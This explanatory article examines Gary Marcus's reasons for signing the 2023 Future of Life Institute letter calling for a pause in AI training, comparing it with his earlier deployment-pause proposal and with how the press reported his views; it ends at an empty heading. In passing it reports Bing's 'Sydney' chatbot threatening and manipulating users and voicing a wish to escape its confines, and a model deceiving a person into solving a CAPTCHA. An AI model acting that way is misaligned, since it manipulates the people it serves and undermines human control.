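# Gary Marcus and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training

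## The pause letter and what Marcus had argued before it

In March 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Marcus worried first about unreliable AI already in wide use, but he also took seriously the long-term risk that far more capable AI will one day escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. The common summary that he signed while rejecting the letter's emphasis on long-term risk is therefore only partly right.

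GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Several companies that build such models say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would far exceed human abilities. People who worried about AI in 2023 disagreed over how much attention to give those prospects and how much to give near-term harm, which is damage from AI already in use, such as disinformation, fraud, bias and exploitative labour practices. They also disagreed over what to halt. In a training pause, developers stop building more powerful models, while in a deployment pause they stop releasing models to the public at scale. The letter called for a training pause, though Marcus had argued for a deployment pause a month earlier.

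### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first learned of the text when the institute asked them to sign it, so its wording is weak evidence of what any one of them, including Marcus, thought.

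The letter argued for a pause on the grounds that laboratories were racing to build and release "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control, and that nobody was planning for the consequences with matching care. OpenAI had written that independent review before training new systems might become important "at some point", and the letter argued that this point had come.

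The letter therefore called on all laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key actor, and if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The proposal was narrow and would have left GPT-4 in use. In answers to questions published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute explained that other AI research could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that only a very small pool of developers were able to train a model more powerful than GPT-4.

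The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", so it was less clear which systems the pause would cover. The institute later suggested using the total computation used in a training run as a proxy for power and pausing runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure. Outsiders would have struggled to supply one. OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's architecture or training data, as Marcus pointed out when he announced that he had signed.

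Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard of proof from criminal trials and a very demanding one for software whose makers cannot predict it. Research was meanwhile to turn towards making the best existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and trustworthy. The drafters also wanted developers to work with policymakers on, at a minimum:

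- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

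The Future of Life Institute conceded that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would push politicians to act and get competing companies to coordinate. The drafters cited as precedents society's restraint over human cloning and over gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. The institute later added the halt biologists called to recombinant DNA experiments before their 1975 conference at Asilomar.

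### Which risks it stressed

The best-known passage of the letter contains four questions, each beginning "Should we", which are the quickest way to see what the drafters emphasised. The first two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and the last two are about nonhuman minds that might replace humans and the loss of control of civilisation.

The letter's question about letting machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth" concerns near-term harm, since chatbots that could produce false text in bulk were already on the market. The question about jobs is also mostly about near-term harm, because existing models could displace some workers, but to "automate away all the jobs" would take something much closer to AGI. The question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" is entirely about long-term risk. The last question, whether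 to risk losing control of civilisation, is usually read as being about long-term risk too, and probably rightly, but it can also mean losing control to the people who run technology companies. The letter's next sentence warns against leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told reporters that the current risk was that "we lose control to a bunch of unelected people in tech companies", according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

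The letter leans more toward future AI than a count of two against two suggests. The threshold applies only to models that did not yet exist. The references also lean toward future AI. The drafters cite twelve books and papers to support their opening claim that AI poses profound risks. About seven are mainly about future AI that is much more capable, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Three are about the effects on society and work of language models like those already in use, and the remaining two cover both subjects. The remedies lean less toward future AI, since watermarks, liability rules and more accurate products would all help against the harms of 2023, whether or not AGI ever arrived.

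The Future of Life Institute gave more attention to present harms after it published the letter. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed bias, disinformation, autonomous weapons, theft of intellectual property and damage to labour markets and the environment before turning to AGI. In its answers to questions, the institute called such harms "deeply concerning" and denied that anyone had to choose between addressing them and addressing the problems of AGI. It also acknowledged that it assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many expected. Marcus did not share the belief that AGI would come that soon, and critics who thought the letter distracted from present harms also attacked that belief.

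### Signatures, real and false

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the Future of Life Institute held it under embargo, and it became public on Tuesday 28 March, after copies had spread on social media. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signatories on the morning of 29 March. Two days later Akhil put the number at over 30,000. A PDF copy that the institute made on 5 May shows only 27,565. The likeliest explanation is that the March figure included names nobody had yet checked. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, again wrote of more than 30,000 on the first anniversary, and the letter's web page now shows 31,810.

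Some of the first signatures were fake. Before the embargo lifted, the names of Bill Gates and Sam Altman appeared near the top of the list. Altman ran OpenAI, so he would have been calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist on the institute's board, confirmed to the journalist Brandon Gorrell that both signatures were fake and said the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Gorrell reported that Altman's name then appeared again, as did that of the rapper Ja Rule. Vice also found fake signatures from people impersonating the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its checks caught up, and it said it had verified the names at the top directly.

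None of this casts doubt on Marcus's signature. He announced it on the day the letter came out, and the Future of Life Institute's PDF lists him among selected prominent signatories as an AI researcher and professor emeritus at New York University.

### Marcus as a critic of language models

Marcus's academic field was psychology and neural science. He also founded an AI company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, and wrote several books, including *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. By 2023 he had been criticising neural networks, the technology underneath LLMs, for 25 years. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he traced the argument to 1998, when he described cases of what researchers now call distribution shift, in which a network does well on inputs that resemble its training data and fails on others. He thinks LLMs have the same weakness. In his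 account, they are extremely good at approximating how people use language, but an approximation gets close to the right answer on familiar cases, while a system has to learn the rule itself to apply it anywhere.

He drew two conclusions from this and published both in Scientific American before the letter. In one article, he argued that AGI was not as imminent as readers might think. In the other, he warned that systems like ChatGPT were entertaining but unreliable and could set off an avalanche of misinformation. The two conclusions are compatible because a machine can be far from general intelligence and still do damage if enough people rely on it. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, posted the day the letter appeared, Marcus called this danger "MAI risk", for mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and connected to the world. He added that his beliefs about LLMs had not changed and that he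 still considered them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

### The February proposal

Marcus first called publicly for a pause in response to Microsoft's launch of a chatbot in its Bing search engine in early February 2023. Within about a week the chatbot, which Microsoft staff knew as "Sydney", was in the news for suggesting that it would harm and blackmail users and for saying it wanted to escape its confines. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. It then emerged that similar incidents had occurred months before the launch.

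Later that month, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, Marcus and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament and former cabinet minister, treated the episode as a failure of oversight. They compared Sydney with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had released in 2016 and withdrawn after it began producing racist abuse. They argued that by 2023 the technology was far better at fooling people, the public had adopted it en masse, and competition between Microsoft and Google was pushing both companies to release poorly vetted products. They added that any company could release an AI system to any number of people overnight, with almost nobody checking it first.

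Marcus and Rempel Garner considered three options. Governments could let the companies regulate themselves, which the two thought foolhardy after the experience of social media. Governments could ban the research outright, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had proposed because he thought AI threatened human existence. They did not dismiss Miller's fear, but they rejected a ban because it could deprive humanity of large advances in science and medicine. They favoured letting research continue under rules while pausing large-scale deployment, such as that of open-ended chatbots "rapidly rolled out to hundreds of millions of customers".

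Marcus and Rempel Garner modelled their proposal on the approval of medicines. A new drug goes first to a small group of patients and then to larger ones, but only when regulators have enough evidence that it is safe. They cited thalidomide as an example of what happens when oversight is loose. Under their scheme, authorities would judge each major AI release on "carefully-delineated evidence of safety". This resembles what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is safe enough for a given use, though Marcus and Rempel Garner did not use the term. Rempel Garner, in *AI is changing at warp speed. Government is crawling along behind*, later described the idea to the Canadian House of Commons in the same way, as a pause in deploying new AI while governments set up a process like the one for drugs.

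Set beside the letter of the following month, the proposal differs on nearly every practical point:

| | Marcus and Rempel Garner, February 2023 | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Wide public release of potentially risky new AI | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| What continues | Research, under safety and ethics rules | Other AI research, and use of products already on the market |
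| For how long | No fixed term | At least six months |
| What ends it | An effective framework for ensuring safety | No explicit condition; experts write safety protocols in the meantime |
| Who acts | Governments | Laboratories, then governments if the laboratories are slow |

The letter's terms would have barred a company from training a successor to GPT-4, even if it kept the model in the laboratory, but would have let it build GPT-4 into a new product for hundreds of millions of people. The essay's terms would have allowed the first and barred the second. The letter's pause would therefore not have stopped another launch like Bing's, which had alarmed Marcus in February. If the danger lies in what a much more capable model might do once it exists, a halt to deployment may come too late. If it lies in flawed software used by millions of people, a halt to training does little about it.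 A government could have adopted both proposals.

The February essay also looked beyond present risks, and one reason it gave for early government action was that the industry was moving towards "technologies that may exceed human cognitive capabilities". Marcus returned to the subject on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 and two weeks before the letter came out. In *Should we worry more about short-term AI risk or long-term AI risk?*, Marcus (2023) discussed both worries and warned against acting as if nothing were happening or assuming that there was unlimited time to decide. Miller, whose ban Marcus had declined to support a few weeks earlier, recommended the post to his followers and noted that Marcus had quoted some of his concerns.

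## What Marcus wrote when he signed

Marcus explained his signature in four posts on his Substack newsletter. He wrote two on 28 March 2023, the day the letter came out, and two more over about the next week, after critics had attacked it. The first two are better evidence of what he was thinking when he signed, because he had little to defend yet. He gives fuller reasons in the later two, but by then he was arguing with people who thought he should not have signed. His views on AI barely change across the four posts, though he becomes much blunter about the letter's faults.

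### Mediocre AI

Marcus disclosed his signature in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, while the letter was still officially under embargo. He wrote that he had signed "earlier this week", and 28 March was a Tuesday, so he probably signed on the Monday. He was writing mainly to clear up confusion about his beliefs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks with whom Marcus had often clashed, had just gone public with his fears about AI, and Marcus had amplified them on Twitter. Some people complained that Marcus was too focused on the long term, others on the short term. Before most people had read the Future of Life Institute's letter, a colleague asked him whether it would "create unjustified fears of imminent AGI", which was the main complaint about its framing.

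Marcus replied that he understood Hinton and Elon Musk to be mostly worried about computers that rapidly improve themselves, which he did not see as an immediate possibility. He called the danger from superintelligent machines "AGI risk". In the near term he was worried about "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI such as Bing's chatbot and GPT-4. He was concerned about how many people used such software and how much access it had to the world.

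In Marcus's view, access matters because the harm someone can do depends more on power than on intelligence. People who were not especially bright have caused plenty of trouble in the past, and a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. By the same reasoning, an error-prone model becomes more dangerous as people connect it to more things, even if it gets no smarter. Marcus cited Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. He also cited OpenAI's observation that a model had tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. He wrote that LLMs had posed little problem as a laboratory curiosity, but that criminals now knew about them and developers were giving them access to the outside world.

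The term "MAI risk" covers two dangers that need different remedies. Unreliable software can cause accidents when it has too much access, and making it more reliable would help. Criminals can also misuse the software, and they may not mind that it is unreliable, since a phishing email only has to be fluent. The more accurate models that the letter asked for would do little to stop fraud and might make it easier.

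As evidence of criminal uses, Marcus cited a report that Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published the day before. Europol warned that LLMs would let fraudsters write phishing messages faster, more convincingly and in far greater numbers, and imitate particular people's style to win victims' trust. It added that terrorists could use the models to gather information, for instance about financing or anonymous file sharing. Marcus went well beyond the passages he quoted, suggesting that terrorists who used LLMs, perhaps alongside mass propaganda, might trigger a nuclear war or release diseases worse than Covid-19. He did not explain how, and he admitted that nobody had any idea how likely this was, only that the probability was above zero.

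This speculation is thin, but it shows that Marcus thought short-term risks could be serious. His short-term scenarios ran from fake news to a very large number of deaths, though he thought they might stop short of literal extinction. Hinton had called the worst outcomes "not inconceivable". Marcus thought this was exactly right, and applied the phrase both to his own scenarios and to the long-term ones of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. He differed from Hinton and Yudkowsky more about how and how soon disaster might happen than about how bad it could be.

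Marcus saw both kinds of risk as problems of control. He did not know when self-improving machines would arrive, but he could see that people had little control over the AI they already had. He therefore wanted to treat LLMs as a "dress rehearsal" for future systems that might be even harder to control. In *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, Marcus (2025) later argued that nobody can hope to align an AI, meaning get it to act as people intend, if it cannot follow rules, and that the LLMs of the time could not reliably follow even the rules of chess. He prefaced this with "Not saying we should pause AI", so he was offering the argument for consideration and not renewing his 2023 call for a pause.

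### The "spirit of the letter"

Later on 28 March, once the letter was public, Marcus published a post a few sentences long, *A temporary pause on training extra large language models*. He wrote that he had "no hand in drafting" the letter and that there were "things to fuss over", naming only its undefined threshold. But he supported "the spirit of the letter", which he understood as a call for people to proceed with caution until they better understood the risks and benefits.

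That principle is very broad. It implies nothing about when AGI will arrive or which risks are worst, and it would justify a pause in deployment, which Marcus had proposed in February, at least as well as a pause in training. His support for the spirit of the letter is therefore weak evidence that he agreed with the details. Marcus also doesn't complain about hype in this post. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* he had reported a colleague's worry about hype and restated his own doubts about imminent AGI, but he had not yet criticised the letter for hype.

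About two days later, Marcus called the letter imperfect and agreed that someone else's concerns about its "hypey-ness" were legitimate. He immediately added that the hype did not weaken the case for reining in systems that companies were already releasing on an unprecedented scale. He probably wrote the post, *The Open Letter Controversy*, on 30 March, because it mentions that he spoke to *The New York Times* the day before, and the newspaper's report on the letter came out on 29 March.

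Marcus's reason is an odd defence of a letter that would have left those systems on the market, and it fits his February proposal better. In April he gave a partial answer, saying that building GPT-5 would mean making an even more powerful version of systems that had already caused problems. A training pause would at least have delayed the next product. The letter also asked for regulation and more reliable models, which addressed his concern more directly than the pause did.

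In the same post Marcus repeated that LLMs were unreliable and not close to AGI, but wrote that they could still "rip apart our social fabric". He blamed a combination of rapid and widespread deployment, irresponsible companies, a lack of regulation and the models' unreliability. All but the last are about how people were using and governing the technology, and this became the theme of his next post.

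He also wrote that many signatories, himself included, were worried "at least as much" about short-term risk as about long-term risk. That wording is compatible with a lot of worry about the long term.

### Signing a pause he did not expect

Marcus gave his fullest account in *I am not afraid of robots. I am afraid of people.*, probably in early April. It responds to a statement by Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers, published on 31 March according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, and precedes his post on a death linked to a chatbot, which he dates to April 2023 in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*.

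Marcus wrote that his worry had risen from 6 to 9, on a scale of 1 to 10, in about a year. The main reason was the companies' behavior rather than the technology itself. A year earlier, he had thought the industry was becoming more responsible. Microsoft seemed to have learned from the failure of its chatbot Tay, and Google was holding back its chatbot LaMDA because it was not ready. Then ChatGPT became popular, and Microsoft saw a chance to take search business from Google. OpenAI, in his view, became a for-profit company in all but name. The Sydney episode seems to have affected him most. He had been sure that Microsoft would withdraw the chatbot after its conversation with Kevin Roose, but the company limited the length of conversations and declared the problem solved within 24 hours. Marcus noted that users could still easily get it to produce egregious misinformation.

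He then wrote that his real reason for signing was that he thought it was time for people to speak up together. He had not believed the moratorium had "any realistic chance of being implemented". By the time he saw the letter, the text was final and perhaps 30 prominent people had signed. He would have preferred his own February proposal. He could have promoted it or criticised the letter in public, but he decided that building a coalition was more important.

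The names already on the list helped to persuade Marcus. He thought Yoshua Bengio, whom he had debated heatedly in public in 2019, was as focused on current reality as he was. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, seemed to have no particular vested interest. Marcus estimated that he agreed about 97% of the time with the software engineer Grady Booch, who also signed, so a letter signed only by people like Booch would have been an echo chamber. A letter also signed by Bengio and Musk could show politicians that people who usually disagreed were worried about the same technology. Marcus thought this had worked "at some level", because Congress had got the message that it could not wait forever.

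Other early signatories reasoned in much the same way. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most were either among the first hundred signatories with public addresses or connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and many worried far more about present problems, such as misinformation and fraud, than about existential risk. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

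Struckman and Kupiec had a small sample, and about three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute. People who signed with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves. Still, the findings make it quite likely that Marcus was right about many of his fellow signatories, and they are better evidence than his own examples. Marcus listed six signatories who, he wrote, had nothing to do with the long-term risk movement, but one was Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and another was Stuart Russell, who had written a book about keeping control of superintelligent machines.

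### Objections to the framing and to the pause

By early April Marcus was listing the letter's faults openly. Only one of them was about framing: the letter was "definitely too hypey around the imminence of artificial general intelligence", and he had "held my nose on that point". The others were practical:

- **Threshold.** Marcus presumed that the limit referred to a model's size, which OpenAI had not disclosed for GPT-4. He wrote that he had held his nose on this point too.
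- **Compliance.** He saw no obvious way to make sure that laboratories obeyed.
- **China.** Chinese developers might carry on regardless.

The objection about hype is independent of the practical objections, which would apply even if AGI were a year away. The practical problems make each other worse. Inspectors cannot check whether a laboratory is complying with a limit they cannot measure, and American companies have less reason to stop if they cannot tell whether Chinese companies have.

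Marcus's own proposal, a pause on deployment, would have suffered less from these problems. A government could easily see whether companies were obeying it, because a company cannot release a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people in secret, though it can train a model that way. A government can also keep an unapproved foreign product off its own market, at least to some extent, but it has no direct way to stop a training run in another country. Marcus's proposal would not have prevented China from developing more capable models, but it was mainly meant to address a different danger.

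Marcus did not expect the pause to happen, so the practical faults may not have mattered much to his decision. His reasoning does less to excuse the hype. If he signed to send a public message, then a misleading impression of how close AGI was would be a flaw in that message. Marcus seems to have judged that politicians would come away with the general warning and not the timeline. He does not argue for this, and his colleague's question on 28 March suggests that at least some people close to the field expected otherwise.

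### Whether he rejected the emphasis on long-term risk

Marcus did not think AGI was imminent, and his first concern was misuse of existing systems. People who summarize his position usually get this right, but they confuse how soon AGI will arrive with whether its dangers deserve attention now. Someone can think AGI is decades away and still want governments to start preparing, especially if preparation is slow. Marcus's stated objection to the letter's framing was about timing. When Hinton told CBS that it was reasonable to worry now about losing control of AI, even though it would not happen in the next year or two, Marcus wrote that he agreed.

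The best evidence for the summary comes from the same post, where Marcus wrote that "we need to stop worrying (just) about Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. This can fairly be read as wanting more attention on criminals and less on robots. But "just" implies that he still thought Skynet deserved some worry, and he was writing about the AI debate in general, not about the letter. He immediately went on to call for hard questions about future technology.

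His April post is hard to reconcile with the summary. In it, Marcus criticised people who refused to sign because the letter emphasised risks they considered less pressing than their own. He called this either/or thinking "deadly" and compared it to cancer researchers belittling people who work on car safety. He is unlikely to have written this if the emphasis on long-term risk had been his main complaint. But the comparison assumes that attention to one risk does not take attention away from another, which many of the letter's critics disputed.

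He kept to this position after the argument over the letter subsided. In early May, after Hinton left Google, Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that the two of them still differed on technical details but had come to agree that AI posed serious risks in both the short and the long term.

He was more sceptical about extinction. At the end of May, Sam Altman and many other business leaders and specialists signed a one-sentence statement calling for action to reduce "the risk of extinction" from AI. Marcus did not sign it, and CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported his doubts the following week. This fits what he wrote in March, that AI might do terrible damage without killing everyone. Extinction is only the worst case of long-term risk, so Marcus could doubt it and still worry about losing control of more capable machines.

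Marcus had a low opinion of LLMs, but he was not complacent about what might follow them. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a later reply to a technology journalist, he wrote that he would bet a lot on LLMs yielding diminishing returns but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason enough to start preparing immediately, partly because a global treaty would take a long time to agree.

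## How his signature was reported

Most people who heard that Marcus had signed the letter probably learned it from the news rather than his Substack. What the reports said about him was accurate, but some gave much more detail than others. The shortest could leave readers thinking he believed superintelligence was near, while some of the more detailed ones could suggest that he saw no long-term danger at all.

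### A name on a list

The Verge named Marcus among several "well-known AI researchers and CEOs", along with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The blog Joe.My.God. reprinted the passage. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* has a similar list but describes Marcus as a "language model critic", which at least hints that he did not believe AGI was imminent.

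A short news story cannot explain why each person signed, and readers tend to assume that everyone on a list signed for the reasons in the letter or for those of the most famous person there. Musk had long warned that AI might threaten human existence. Readers who knew nothing about Marcus could easily have assumed that he shared Musk's fears and was another expert who thought AGI was close. They would have been seriously mistaken, because Marcus had spent years arguing that LLMs were not a route to AGI.

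### "The spirit is right"

Reuters quoted Marcus as saying, "The letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right", and adding that people needed to slow down until they better understood the ramifications. Hendrix (2023) repeated the quotation in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press. Marcus's comments are very close to his short Substack post of 28 March.

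Readers could tell from the quote that Marcus had reservations, but not what they were. He later called the letter "too hypey", and may have had that in mind when he said it "isn't perfect", but the only fault he had named in his post was the undefined threshold. Reporters writing on 29 March can hardly be blamed for leaving out the objection about hype, which he had not yet made in public.

The quote is also vague about what should slow down. A month earlier, Marcus had proposed a halt to large-scale deployment, but readers would naturally assume that he wanted a halt to training, as the letter proposed. Hendrix did not mention his earlier proposal, and neither did the longer reports in *The New York Times*, the Associated Press and VentureBeat. Leaving it out seems more important than leaving out his doubts about AGI, because it concerns what he wanted governments to do.

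Marcus also told *The New York Times* that there was "a perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, mass adoption, a lack of rules and many "unknowns", and VentureBeat repeated the line. From this quote alone, a reader could tell that he was alarmed, but not that he thought LLMs were unreliable and far from general intelligence. Someone who had just read the letter's warning about "ever more powerful digital minds" might well have thought the "unknowns" referred to those minds.

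### Reports that explained the difference

Later versions of The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.* (2023) distinguish signatories known for warning that AI could destroy humanity from others, "including Mr. Marcus", who were more concerned about near-term dangers, such as disinformation and people relying on chatbots for medical and emotional advice.

In early April, Marcus wrote that he had never thought the moratorium had a realistic chance. He had already told The New York Times on 29 March that signatories might find it difficult to persuade companies and other researchers to accept one. The interview supports his later account, but "difficult" is milder than what he wrote in April, so it doesn't rule out hindsight or an attempt to distance himself from a proposal that critics had attacked. He was more hopeful about the letter's effect on opinion, and called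 its publication a really important moment in the history of AI, "and maybe humanity".

The Associated Press drew on Marcus's post about "mediocre AI" in *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the report, as *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt*. O'Brien wrote that Marcus disagreed with signatories who were worried about "the near-term prospect" of machines that improve themselves beyond human control. He was more worried about mediocre AI in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists.

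Without the words "near-term prospect", the sentence would mean that Marcus disagreed with people who worried about losing control of AI, which is roughly the common summary of his position. The Associated Press did not make that mistake, and ended with his warning that "with future technology, things could well get worse", but a hurried reader could make it. Readers could just as easily misremember the phrase "more concerned" in *The New York Times* as "only concerned". "More concerned" is also slightly stronger than what Marcus wrote the next day, that he and many other signatories worried "at least as much" about short-term risk as about long-term risk.

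VentureBeat gave the clearest account of his views on AGI, using tweets in which he answered the letter's critics. Marcus wrote that he did not agree with every part of the letter but "didn't let perfect be the enemy of the good". He was still sceptical of LLMs, which he considered shallow and not close to AGI, but he thought they could do real damage. He supported the letter's "overall spirit" and had promoted it because he thought people desperately needed to have this conversation. The tweets VentureBeat reported do not mention long-term risk, so readers could still have inferred from his low opinion of LLMs that he was not worried about what might come after them.

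### Misinformation as his reason

The following week, Marcus explained himself at greater length on public radio. Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), published on 5 April, reports that he signed because of concerns about misinformation. He told the interviewer, Meghan McCarty Carino, that his most immediate concern was the 2024 election, which he expected to be "a train wreck". He worried less about any single fake than about volume. He thought propagandists could produce many versions of a false story, each with photographs and the look of a real publication, until people stopped believing anything.

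Misinformation was clearly a large part of Marcus's reason for signing, but he gave others in the same interview. He objected to companies connecting unreliable software to everything from cars to nuclear systems. He compared ChatGPT to a bull in a china shop, and thought the problem of controlling such systems was "only going to get worse". He also wanted international rules, because he thought a different policy in every country would suit neither the companies nor society. Italy had just banned ChatGPT, while the United Kingdom had proposed to do without a central AI regulator.

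McCarty Carino suggested to Marcus that he was more concerned about existing AI than about future developments, and more concerned about malicious people than malicious machines. Marcus replied, "That's 100% true", then added that "these things are not exclusive". Quoting only the first half of his answer would support the claim that he put present dangers first, but it would also misleadingly suggest that he dismissed future ones.

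His next remark is better evidence for the common summary. He supposed that some people had signed because they feared losing control of the machines altogether, "and you can be worried about that or not". He sounds less worried there than in anything he had written on Substack about long-term risk. But he then argued that people already lacked proper control of ChatGPT, so he may have meant only that people could support the letter without settling the long-term question.

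### The extinction statement

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) quoted it in full. Many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement, including Altman.

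In an interview for the news agency AFP, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, Jammot (2023) reported that Marcus had signed the open letter calling for a pause but not the later statement on extinction risk. AFP did not quote him on why he had not signed the statement, but his other remarks make the likely reason fairly clear. In the text that CGTN carried, he said he was not personally very concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because the scenarios were not very concrete. He also thought it fair to ask people building general AI, some of whom had signed the statement, why they worked on it if they believed it might end humanity.

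The pause letter proposed a demanding measure and gave several reasons for it, so people could sign for whichever reasons they found convincing. The extinction statement proposed no particular measure, but it gave only one reason for concern, and Marcus had doubts about that reason.

AFP's headline was blunter than the interview, in which Marcus said existential threats might "currently" be overblown. He also told AFP he was worried about people building AI systems they could not control very well. In March, he had suggested that misuse of LLMs might lead to nuclear war, without explaining how. He now gave a possible scenario in which someone uses AI to manipulate markets and cause mayhem, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates. "Extinction? I don't know", he said. His view had hardly changed since his post of 28 March, which he opened by asking whether AI was going to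 kill everyone and answering "I don't know, and you don't either."

### Whether he was unusual

Other signatories besides Marcus had reservations, and some stated them publicly within a day. WIRED's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, from 29 March, quotes Peter Stone, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, who did not agree with everything in the letter and was not worried about existential dangers himself. Stone signed because OpenAI had replaced its model with GPT-4 before people had time to learn how they could use and misuse ChatGPT. Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted to "hit the pause button" to consider the risks of rapid deployment, which is close to what Marcus had proposed in February. Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the organisers to remove his name a day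 after signing.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged the disagreement on 31 March. When asked about signatories who had hedged, it replied, "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent", and said it did not think full consensus was possible on such difficult issues. The institute had an interest in presenting a divided group as a broad coalition, but no obvious reason to invent the disagreement.

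The best evidence on how common such reservations were comes from the MIT course paper by Struckman and Kupiec. They report that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publishing the letter. These early signatories gave the letter much of its credibility, but the press paid almost no attention to most of them and covered Marcus unusually fully by comparison.

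Struckman and Kupiec offered the signatories they contacted a half-hour interview or an online form. Respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and reasons were both wrong, but signed because its prominent signatories could give it public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, had weighed it up and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

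Few contributors had expected a pause, but some hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious, since any that slowed down alone would lose ground to competitors. The contributors' worries about AI ranged from voice-cloning scams and lost jobs to the concentration of power in a few companies. A few shared the letter's focus on existential risk. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind.

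Moshe Vardi's view was closer to Marcus's. He told Struckman and Kupiec that doomsday "is not upon us", declined to say whether it was coming, and wanted people to deal with present dangers. Marcus also put present dangers first, but he was more willing than Vardi to argue publicly for preparing for later ones at the same time.

The study is good evidence that reservations like his were common among early signatories, but poor evidence of how common, because its sample was small and self-selected. At least one of the people it quotes, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter. The interviewees also approved how the paper represented them, which guards against misquotation but gave them a chance to tidy up their reasons.

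Another problem is that most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism of the letter. By then it was easy for interviewees to say they had never expected a pause, and perhaps a little embarrassing for them to say otherwise. Stone's and Marcus's remarks from 29 March do not have this weakness, so they are valuable even though they are only two cases.

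The signatories were still giving different reasons in September, when the Future of Life Institute collected statements from eight of them for *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that, without action, people might lose control of the planet to an "alien intelligence" within a few years. Marcus complained that no new laws had passed, that no major company had committed to transparency about its training data, and that nobody had found a way to stop LLMs "from making stuff up". He said that criminals and other bad actors were starting to exploit the models, and that he was at least as concerned as in March.

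## What his critics said and how he answered

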